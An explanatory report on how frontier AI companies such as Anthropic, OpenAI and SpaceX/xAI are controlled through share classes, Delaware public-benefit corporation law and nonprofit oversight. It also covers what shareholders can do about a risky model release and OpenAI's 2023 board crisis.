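# Governance of frontier AI companies through large shareholdings and public-benefit charters

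## How are AI companies controlled, and what can a large shareholder do?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI in 2026. All are business corporations whose shareholders expect a return, but some of the harm their models could do would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Founders, investors and policymakers have tried to address this mismatch through ownership and legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI have charters that name a public benefit, and at each company a body with a public mission (a trust at Anthropic, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI) chooses directors. Some proposals would have governments hold shares.

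These arrangements matter most in safety tradeoffs, which are decisions where lowering a risk to the public would reduce a company's revenue, slow it down or weaken its competitive position. Much safety work costs a company little or even helps it sell its products. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it argued that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and said it had built the trust mainly for rare and extreme ones. Anthropic made a safety tradeoff with Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong at cybersecurity, by letting only a limited group use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

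### From the shareholders to a release decision

Suppose a company has finished training a model. Its testers find that the model sometimes helps a novice break into a corporate network, and they ask for six more weeks to measure the problem and reduce it. A rival plans to release a similar model in two weeks. The delay would cost the company sales, and some customers would sign with the rival and stay.

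In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and oversee the executives, and the executives decide which models to train and when to release them. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware's guide to this law lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions.

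The chief executive can therefore order the six-week delay without asking anyone. The board can order it over the chief executive's objection, or cancel it, and can dismiss a chief executive who resists. Shareholders can do none of this directly. Even someone with 90% of the votes has no right, as a shareholder, to tell the company to ship on Tuesday, and has to change the board and wait for the new directors to act. Section 141(k) usually lets holders of a majority of the votes remove directors without giving a reason. H2O, a library of open legal casebooks, explains this provision in its guide to the statute.

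A single majority shareholder can often replace a board in days, but thousands of scattered owners need a campaign that runs for months, and by then the six weeks are over. Scattered owners influence a decision like this one mostly in advance, because executives know they may lose their jobs at the next election or the one after if they make a run of unpopular choices.

A delay is also easier to undo than a release. A board can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a company has published them. If the company instead runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model but can't undo what users have already done with it. Anyone who wants to stop a release therefore has to hear about it beforehand.

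A charter can change who has authority over a company's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the company's restructuring.

### What directors may do with shareholders' money

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Directors who hold back a profitable product are almost never breaching these duties.

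The reason is the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on reasonable information, and in the honest belief that their decision served the company. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption, for instance by proving a conflict of interest or gross negligence, and the judge does not ask whether the decision was the best available. In the example, the directors could record that a hacking scandal would bring lawsuits, frighten corporate customers and invite regulation, and that six weeks is a small sacrifice to avoid one. If they reasonably relied on the testers' expertise, Section 141(e) protects them further. The board of an ordinary corporation can already justify a lot of spending on safety this way.

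The same rule would protect the directors if they released the model immediately. It would protect them less if they announced that the delay would never repay the company and that they were ordering it purely for the public's sake. A public-benefit corporation mostly avoids this problem because its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

Being allowed to spend on safety does not give directors a reason to do so. Anthropic has argued that, in the standard corporate form, every mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. That seems right for a company with scattered owners. But where one person holds most of the votes, the directors answer to that person, who may want something other than the highest return.

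### Share classes

A shareholder can own much of a company without controlling it, because a company may issue several share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the public holds 80 with one vote each and the founder holds 20 with ten votes each. The founder owns 20% of the company but casts 200 of the 280 votes, about 71%.

SpaceX uses this design. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On June 30, 2026, Musk held 48.4% of the company and more than 82% of the votes, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Anthropic went further in separating votes from profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*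 (2026) describes one share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, and another class with a full claim on profits and no vote.

Unequal voting rights used to be uncommon among companies going public in the United States. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public there had more than one class of stock, compared with roughly 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

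### What a large shareholder can do

A shareholder's strongest power is electing and removing directors, which depends entirely on votes. A controlling shareholder, meaning a holder or group with enough votes to decide most shareholder questions, can install a board that favours the delay or one that opposes it. Other shareholders need allies, and at Anthropic even that would not be enough, because all the buyers of ordinary shares together have 49.9% of the general vote.

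A veto lets its holder block a decision but not start one. Some vetoes come from voting power, since mergers and charter changes need shareholders' approval and a large enough bloc can refuse it. Others come from a contract or a special share and do not depend on how many votes the holder has. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to refuse a sale of the business or a new issue of stock, and a government can hold a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions. In Delaware, Judge Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled that the market practice of granting vetoes by contract could not override Section 141(a), which gives a company's board the authority to manage it, but in 2024 the legislature changed the statute to allow such contracts. Investors' vetoes usually cover a company's finances and its existence as a separate business. A right to block a particular product,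 like the one OpenAI's nonprofit holds, is unusual.

Shareholders do not need voting power to have information rights. Delaware shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect certain corporate records. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular accounts, and sometimes for an observer who sits in on board meetings without voting. These rights do not ordinarily cover the test results of an unreleased model, which a shareholder worried about the release would want to see. A company listed on a stock market must disclose more financial information to everyone, but securities rules then restrict what it may tell one favoured investor in private.

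Shareholders can also sue without winning a vote, and in some places they need very few shares to do so. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that a man with nine Tesla shares persuaded a court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, though Musk won it back on appeal. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has blocked most such suits. It uses a provision of Texas law to bar suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, a stake worth $45 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. It also sends disputes to arbitration and forbids class actions. Even where suits are allowed, one over a delayed release would have to overcome the business judgment rule. A suit over a reckless release would come after the harm, but it stands a slightly better chance because Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly ignore warnings as disloyal.

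A shareholder without votes may have the most influence by supplying money and computing power. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the companies that own them are often investors too. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). After the November 2026 listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, and both also rent computing capacity to Anthropic.

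A supplier can have this kind of influence without owning shares. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, whose models compete with its own, $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion in total, to use a data centre in Tennessee, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Contracts limit what a supplier can threaten while they are in force, so its bargaining power is greatest when the parties sign or renew. Suppliers can also depend on AI companies. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and sells it cloud services, took in $10 billion from their commercial agreements in the quarter to September 30, 2026, nearly 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). A supplier paid by usage earns less while a model is being tested, which gives it some reason to want an earlier release.

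Finally, a large shareholder can sell its shares, which again requires no votes. A large sale can lower the share price, making it more expensive for the company to raise capital and reducing the value of its employees' stock. But the seller loses money first. Based on figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $1.9 billion, so a sale that lowered the price by $5 would cost it up to $9.5 billion. The buyer may also care less about safety than the seller did. At Anthropic, the buyer may gain votes the seller never had, because the non-voting shares generally become voting shares when an unrelated party buys them.

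### When does a shareholder gain from a delay?

Having a lever is one thing and wanting to pull it is another. A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, separates the shareholders who gain from a delay from those who lose. Let *L* be what the delay costs the company, after subtracting any losses of its own that the company avoids. Let *H* be the expected harm to everyone else that the delay prevents, in money. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company and bears a fraction *d* of the harm gains from the delay when

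*dH > sL*.

For society as a whole, both fractions equal one, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *H* exceeds *L*. A shareholder whose *d* is smaller than *s* will want too few delays by that standard.

Suppose the six-week delay costs the company $2 billion and makes a wave of cyberattacks that would do $1 trillion of damage one percentage point less likely. Then *L* is $2 billion and *H* is $10 billion, so society should want the delay.

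Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's figures imply about 13 billion shares in total, so *s* is about 1.8% for each founder. The delay costs each founder about $36 million. If the harm falls equally on eight billion people, each founder's part of the benefit is $1.25. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which cuts the personal cost to about $7 million, still far more than the benefit.

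That calculation leaves out the founder's conscience, which matters a good deal. If the founder counts other people's losses at even half a cent on the dollar, *d* becomes 0.005, the benefit rises to $50 million, and the delay is worth its cost. The calculation also fails for the worst risks, because someone who thinks a model might kill everyone, themselves included, has a selfish reason for caution that an equal share of a monetary loss doesn't capture.

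Now suppose a diversified fund owns 5% of this company and 5% of every other listed company. The delay costs the fund $100 million. If 40% of the damage from the cyberattacks would fall on listed companies, the fund bears 5% of that 40%, so *d* is 2%, the benefit is $200 million, and the fund's investors gain from the delay. The fund's size doesn't affect whether it gains, because the 5% applies to both the cost and the benefit. Any fund that holds the same share of every listed company gains if the harm to listed companies exceeds *L*, which in this example is a fifth of the total damage. If the harm falls mostly on people's health, privacy or lives, little of it reduces the value of the fund's portfolio, and the fund is better off with the early release.

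Competition can reduce both the fund's loss from a delay and the harm the delay prevents. Some of the $2 billion in lost sales would go to rivals in which the fund also owns shares, so the delay costs it less than $100 million. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay prevents much less than $10 billion in harm. An investor that also supplies cloud computing, such as Amazon, has to include lost computing revenue in the cost of the delay.

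### Who holds voting control

The shareholders with the strongest financial reason to want a delay often don't have enough votes to decide the outcome. At SpaceX and Anthropic, one person or a small group can outvote everyone else, so a diversified fund's votes can't decide a contested election. Both are "controlled companies" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts them from some of its governance requirements.

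Holdings change quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). By September 2026, Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24%. OpenAI was still private then, though it had filed confidentially for a listing in June (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026). Musk combined SpaceX and xAI in 2026 (CNA, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*), so his position at SpaceX now covers xAI too.

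| Company | Who holds voting control | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of seven directors; the seven co-founders jointly direct 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them | October 2025 |
| Alphabet | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes through ten-vote shares | Early 2025 |
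| Meta | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has about three fifths of the votes through ten-vote shares | Early 2025 |
| Microsoft | Nobody; each share carries one vote, and no holder comes near a majority | Early 2025 |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk has more than 82% of the votes | August 2026 |

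## What does a public-benefit corporation charter require?

Delaware law requires the directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC), a kind of for-profit corporation the state created in 2013, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation can usually defend a six-week delay as good business, but this requirement lets PBC directors defend one even if it is bad business. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business.

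### The ordinary corporation: eBay v. Newmark

Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of craigslist, the classified-ads site, and ran it largely as a free community service. eBay owned the rest and had started a competing site. In 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for someone to build a larger stake. They wanted to keep eBay from taking over after their deaths and running craigslist for profit.

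In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the poison pill. He held that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot justify such a measure by saying they do not want to maximise the company's value to its shareholders. Cook (2026) quotes Chandler's standard that directors must seek "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders" in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors.

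Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had used corporate power against another shareholder and given a public-spirited reason for it. Chandler did not order craigslist to start charging for ads, and a board can nearly always argue that a free service attracts users and will make money later. The directors of an ordinary AI company therefore need a business reason for a delay, while a PBC's directors could record in the minutes that they are ordering it to protect the people whose networks would be attacked.

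### Three interests, without weights

Delaware's rules for public-benefit corporations (PBCs) are in sections 361 to 368 of its corporation law, published as Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Preventing harm counts, so an AI company could name "fewer cyberattacks" as its public benefit. The rest of Delaware corporation law still applies, so shareholders elect the directors as in other corporations.

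The board's central duty, set out in Section 365(a), is to manage the company "in a manner that balances" the three interests. The statute assigns them no weights, gives none priority and sets no minimum for any.

In the earlier example, the delay cost the company $2 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected harm to others. A board that compared the two sums would order the delay. But a board could count outsiders' losses at ten cents on the dollar, valuing the prevented harm at $1 billion, and release the model. It would still have balanced the interests, and under the text of the statute it would have done its duty as fully as the first board.

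The company must also report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years. Section 366 requires the report to include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that reviews companies' social and environmental practices, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

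Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Boston 25 News that many people inside AI companies sincerely believe that what they are building is good for humanity, and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. A company that chooses its own measures could satisfy Section 366 by counting safety papers published and customers served, while leaving out the releases its own testers had advised against.

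### How the law protects directors

Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision fails the last condition only if every sensible person would reject it, so informed and disinterested directors can make a very bad decision without breaching those duties.

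The requirement that directors be "disinterested" is also easier to meet than it sounds. Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. An Anthropic founder on the board who voted for an early release that raised the value of their own shares would normally still count as disinterested.

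Directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) would rarely owe damages, even if they never balanced the interests they are required to balance. Delaware lets companies state in their charters that directors will not pay damages for carelessness, though directors must still pay for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when there is no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Before 2020, a PBC had to opt in to this protection. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, approved on July 16, 2020, made it the default.

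Plaintiffs can hope mainly for a court order, and an order to stop a release is useful only if the court issues it before the release.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only if they hold enough stock. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack might sue the developer for negligence, but it can't sue the directors for breaching the balancing duty. One practical reason for such a rule is to limit who can sue. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so if beneficiaries could sue, anyone could challenge any of its product decisions.

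Section 367 requires shareholders who file suit to own, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Two percent of that is $35 billion, but a plaintiff needs to hold only $2 million in shares, which a wealthy individual or a modest charity could afford.

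The $2 million alternative does not exist for private companies. OpenAI's announcement of its new structure, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. The whole company was therefore worth about $500 billion, and a balancing suit would have required $10 billion of stock. The Foundation and Microsoft each owned far more than that, but most employees and smaller funds would have had to join with other shareholders to sue. If OpenAI lists its shares, the required holding will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million. That would make balancing suits much easier to bring, though a stock-market listing can weaken public-purpose controls in other ways.

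Before 2020 the section covered only derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. The threshold now applies to every kind of suit to enforce the balancing duty. Derivative plaintiffs must also satisfy Section 327, which generally requires them to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. An activist therefore can't buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and bring a derivative suit over it. An ordinary corporation has no minimum holding for derivative suits, according to H2O, but its shareholders also have no balancing duty to enforce.

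Motive may be a bigger obstacle than the threshold. Shareholders usually sue because they have lost money. Someone who sued to make a PBC more cautious would pay legal fees and reduce the short-term value of their own shares, with little prospect of damages. The most likely plaintiff is an organisation that bought shares so that it could sue.

### The MPower case

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook's decision in *Drakes Landing* on July 29, 2026, was the first by a Delaware court to rule directly on the duties of PBC directors. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower needed a cash balance of $17 million by the end of January 2025 to comply with its loan agreements. Two investment funds that held 25.5% of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million in new financing if they could also convert the old debt into shares, eventually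 at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would give the two funds nearly 85% of the company.

A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, invited other offers and then accepted the funds' proposal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a shareholder vote, but the company never held one.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook dismissed the case. Their complaint that the committee did not look hard enough for a better deal concerned only the first of the three interests. They first argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook ruled that this argument came too late and rested on no specific facts, and noted that they could have demanded the company's records before suing. Cook equated the requirement of sound judgment with the law of corporate waste,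 under which a decision fails only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. The deal passed this test because MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

The ruling leaves some doubt about what a future plaintiff would have to prove. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests", and these plaintiffs had alleged a failure on one. The opinion does not settle whether it would be enough to show that an AI company's board studied its sales forecasts closely but never asked about the danger to the public. It should be enough, if balancing means anything. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant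 protection. All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its listing.

The plaintiffs had also accused the two funds of helping the directors breach their duties. That claim failed along with the main one because there was no breach to assist. By the same reasoning, an investor that pressed an AI company to release a model early would be safe from this kind of claim if the board's decision met the conditions of Section 365(b).

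Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises boards, warned that the public-benefit form is "not a free pass" and that directors should clearly identify the interests they are weighing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*. This is a modest demand, but meeting it produces a written record that a shareholder may later be able to inspect.

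No court had yet decided whether a public-benefit corporation's directors gave the public too little weight. Investors brought the first case because they thought the directors had undervalued their interests.

### Choosing between buyers

*Drakes Landing* changed the law on selling a public-benefit corporation (PBC). When the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best price reasonably available. They cannot favor a lower bidder on the grounds that it would treat employees, customers or society better. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price first, since the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Courts may still examine the sale more closely than an everyday business decision.

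Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Gadinis told the Associated Press that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth.

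Delaware courts have allowed boards to turn down generous offers when the directors believed the company would be worth more if it stayed independent. Twitter's directors would have needed a reason like that to refuse Musk, and distrusting him as a steward of public debate would not have qualified. If Twitter had been a public-benefit corporation, its directors could have refused him for the sake of its users, or accepted $48 a share from a buyer they trusted over $54 from one they didn't.

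The shareholders would still have had to approve the $48 deal, and they might well have voted it down and replaced the board. A PBC charter gives directors freedom to choose a buyer but does not require shareholders to approve their choice. That freedom is also of limited use at a company like Anthropic, where the founders' 50.1% of the general vote is already an obstacle to an unwelcome bid.

### Two purpose clauses and a delayed release

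Anthropic's charter of May 7, 2026 commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Under OpenAI Group's charter, dated October 28, 2025, the company's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. CNA quotes both charters. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, says the nonprofit foundation that controls the company has the same mission.

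Anthropic has changed the wording of its charter. In the 2021 version, the company promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware (Willison, 2026).

The current clauses define the benefit differently. Anthropic's describes an activity, so building advanced AI is part of the public purpose, and slowing down does not automatically serve that purpose. Any restraint in the clause comes from the word "responsibly". OpenAI's clause describes an outcome and ties it to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Directors could disagree about whether a particular model has much to do with that outcome. Neither clause specifies a harm to avoid or a test that a model must pass.

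OpenAI's charter also has a rule that may matter more than the purpose clause. CNA reports that on safety and security issues, the board must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) had warned that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed the directors. They had wanted the charter to put the mission first in all decisions, but OpenAI did so only for safety and security. OpenAI has also made separate safety commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

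Both charters would permit the six-week delay, and the directors could openly give the danger to the public as their reason.

Both charters would also permit an immediate release. Anthropic's directors could record that they had read the test results, weighed the $2 billion loss to shareholders and the needs of waiting customers, and decided that a one-point reduction in the chance of a disaster did not justify waiting. OpenAI's directors could not consider the $2 billion if they treated the question as one of safety. But they could reason that a rival would release a similar model in two weeks anyway, and that humanity is better off if the more careful company keeps its lead. Commercial arguments can often be rephrased as arguments about the mission in this way. The rule still excludes the crudest commercial arguments, and it forces the directors to give a reason that someone can later check.

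Both charters impose mostly procedural requirements. Directors have to know what they are deciding, so a board that avoided hearing from the testers would lose the protection of Section 365(b), at least on a sensible reading of *Drakes Landing*. But the duty falls on the board, and chief executives make most release decisions. If this release decision never reached the directors, a plaintiff would have to argue that they should have ensured it did.

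A public-benefit charter forbids very little. On Cook's reading of "sound judgment", a decision fails the test only if the company received essentially nothing in return. Harm to the public is not part of the test, so a profitable but dangerous release passes easily. A decision to shelve a finished model permanently would be more likely to fail, though the directors could argue that the public benefit was what they got in return. OpenAI's mission-only rule might forbid more, since a board that released a model purely to hit a sales target would be breaking its own charter. No court has said how that rule fits with the protection in Section 365(b).

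Slow litigation also favours the release. The MPower plaintiffs sued on August 6, 2025. The court refused their request to expedite the case, and they waited almost a year for a ruling.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model amid security concerns, according to CNA. An ordinary board could have made the same decision, so the episode is weak evidence that the charter rule had any effect.

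### Adopting the form and dropping it

A company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment and the shareholders vote on it. The original 2013 law required approval from 90% of the outstanding shares for a conversion, and a 2015 amendment lowered that to two-thirds. The 2020 amendments removed the special requirement in both directions, so the usual majority of the outstanding shares is enough (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law*, 2020). They also ended a special right that let shareholders who opposed a conversion have the company buy their shares at a value set by a court.

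These thresholds count all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. If 80% of shares are voted, a majority of the outstanding shares requires more than 62.5% of the votes cast. A two-thirds threshold would have required about 83%. The lower threshold makes it easier for listed companies both to adopt the form and to leave it. The software company Veeva adopted it in 2021.

A company can write a higher threshold into its charter, but few have. A study of all nineteen PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed for mergers, found only four whose charters required a supermajority to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit (author's summary in EIN Presswire, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). Most of the other fifteen had supermajority rules for other matters, which suggests that their lawyers knew how to protect a provision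 they cared about.

At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to pass an ordinary amendment unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The board would first have to propose the amendment, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The prospectus addresses what happens if the trust's special share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, though only while those provisions remain in force.

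Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, but later gave up the status. In August 2025, CNBC reported from Nevada state records that xAI had ended it by May 9, 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. The change went largely unnoticed. In December 2024, Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism* still presented xAI as a leading example of a benefit corporation and asked whether investors in its latest $5 billion funding round had overlooked the risks of the form.

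xAI's decision to give up its public-benefit status shows that a private company dominated by one person may face few obstacles to doing so, though it doesn't test Delaware's rules because Nevada's statute governed xAI. A listed PBC would have to make the change more publicly, by asking its shareholders to vote on the amendment in a public filing.

### Legal cover, or something more?

One view is that the charter mainly protects directors who already want to be cautious. In line with this view, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the corporate form as one that "allows" the board to pursue the mission alongside profit. Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but also warns investors that the company cannot promise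 to achieve that purpose. Nearly everything in the statute supports the same view, including that it sets no weights for the interests directors must balance and does not let beneficiaries sue. The experience of Newmark and Buckmaster, who lacked this kind of protection, shows that it has some value, but it does not constrain a board that prefers profit.

The other view is that the charter affects who joins and invests in the company, long before anyone considers suing. Employees who want to work for a careful company may choose a PBC, and investors who dislike the idea may stay away, so over the years the company gathers people who expect it to keep its promise. Mondaq's article cites competition for talent and investors as a reason AI start-ups choose the form. According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the filing, Anthropic's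 prospectus presents devotion to the mission as an advantage in hiring and lists drifting away from the mission as a risk to the company's culture.

A public-benefit charter may help a company recruit, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's appeal to recruits is self-reported, and the company credits its mission, which it could have had without the legal form. Google attracted many idealistic engineers with "Don't be evil", a motto with no legal force. The charter itself would make a broken promise easier to prove and more embarrassing, though xAI's exit from public-benefit status suggests that even this depends on somebody checking the records.

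Anthropic told buyers of its shares that the board might not resolve conflicts between the three interests in their favour, CNA reports, so shareholders have been warned about decisions such as a costly delay. Etsy, the online marketplace, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it did not pursue becoming a PBC. When Anthropic first filed for its listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of its PBC status. A discount would suggest that the market expected the charter to cost shareholders money. It would be hard to isolate in Anthropic's share price, because buyers were also accepting the founders' control, the trust's power over the board and the risk, which the company itself warns about, that its technology could be catastrophic.

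## How much control has a nonprofit had over OpenAI?

A public-benefit charter leaves the hard choices to the directors, so it matters a lot who appoints them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit has always had that power. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has had less say over the business as a whole, but it still appoints the company's directors and has a written right to stop the release of a model.

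### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware charity. OpenAI (2025) later told California's attorney general that the founders believed a public charity would serve their mission best. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator, set up a corporation without stock, so no shareholders could elect or remove directors. Instead, bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

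Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary managed by the nonprofit. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

Investors in the subsidiary bought a right to its profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 for the first investors. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

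The cap hardly changed the incentives behind an ordinary release decision, because investors still below it gained from every extra dollar of profit. It would have mattered if AI had made OpenAI one of the richest companies in history, because most of the money would then have gone to a charity.

Two other features did more to protect the mission. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above profit, and the nonprofit's board could intervene in any decision the company made. OpenAI had also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

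### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. They needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

On Friday, November 17, the four removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting beforehand. The four removed him from the board as well, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

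Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and spent the weekend trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. Investors pressed the board to reverse itself, but on Sunday night it hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, to run the company.

Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff were free to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to do so unless the board resigned and Altman returned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

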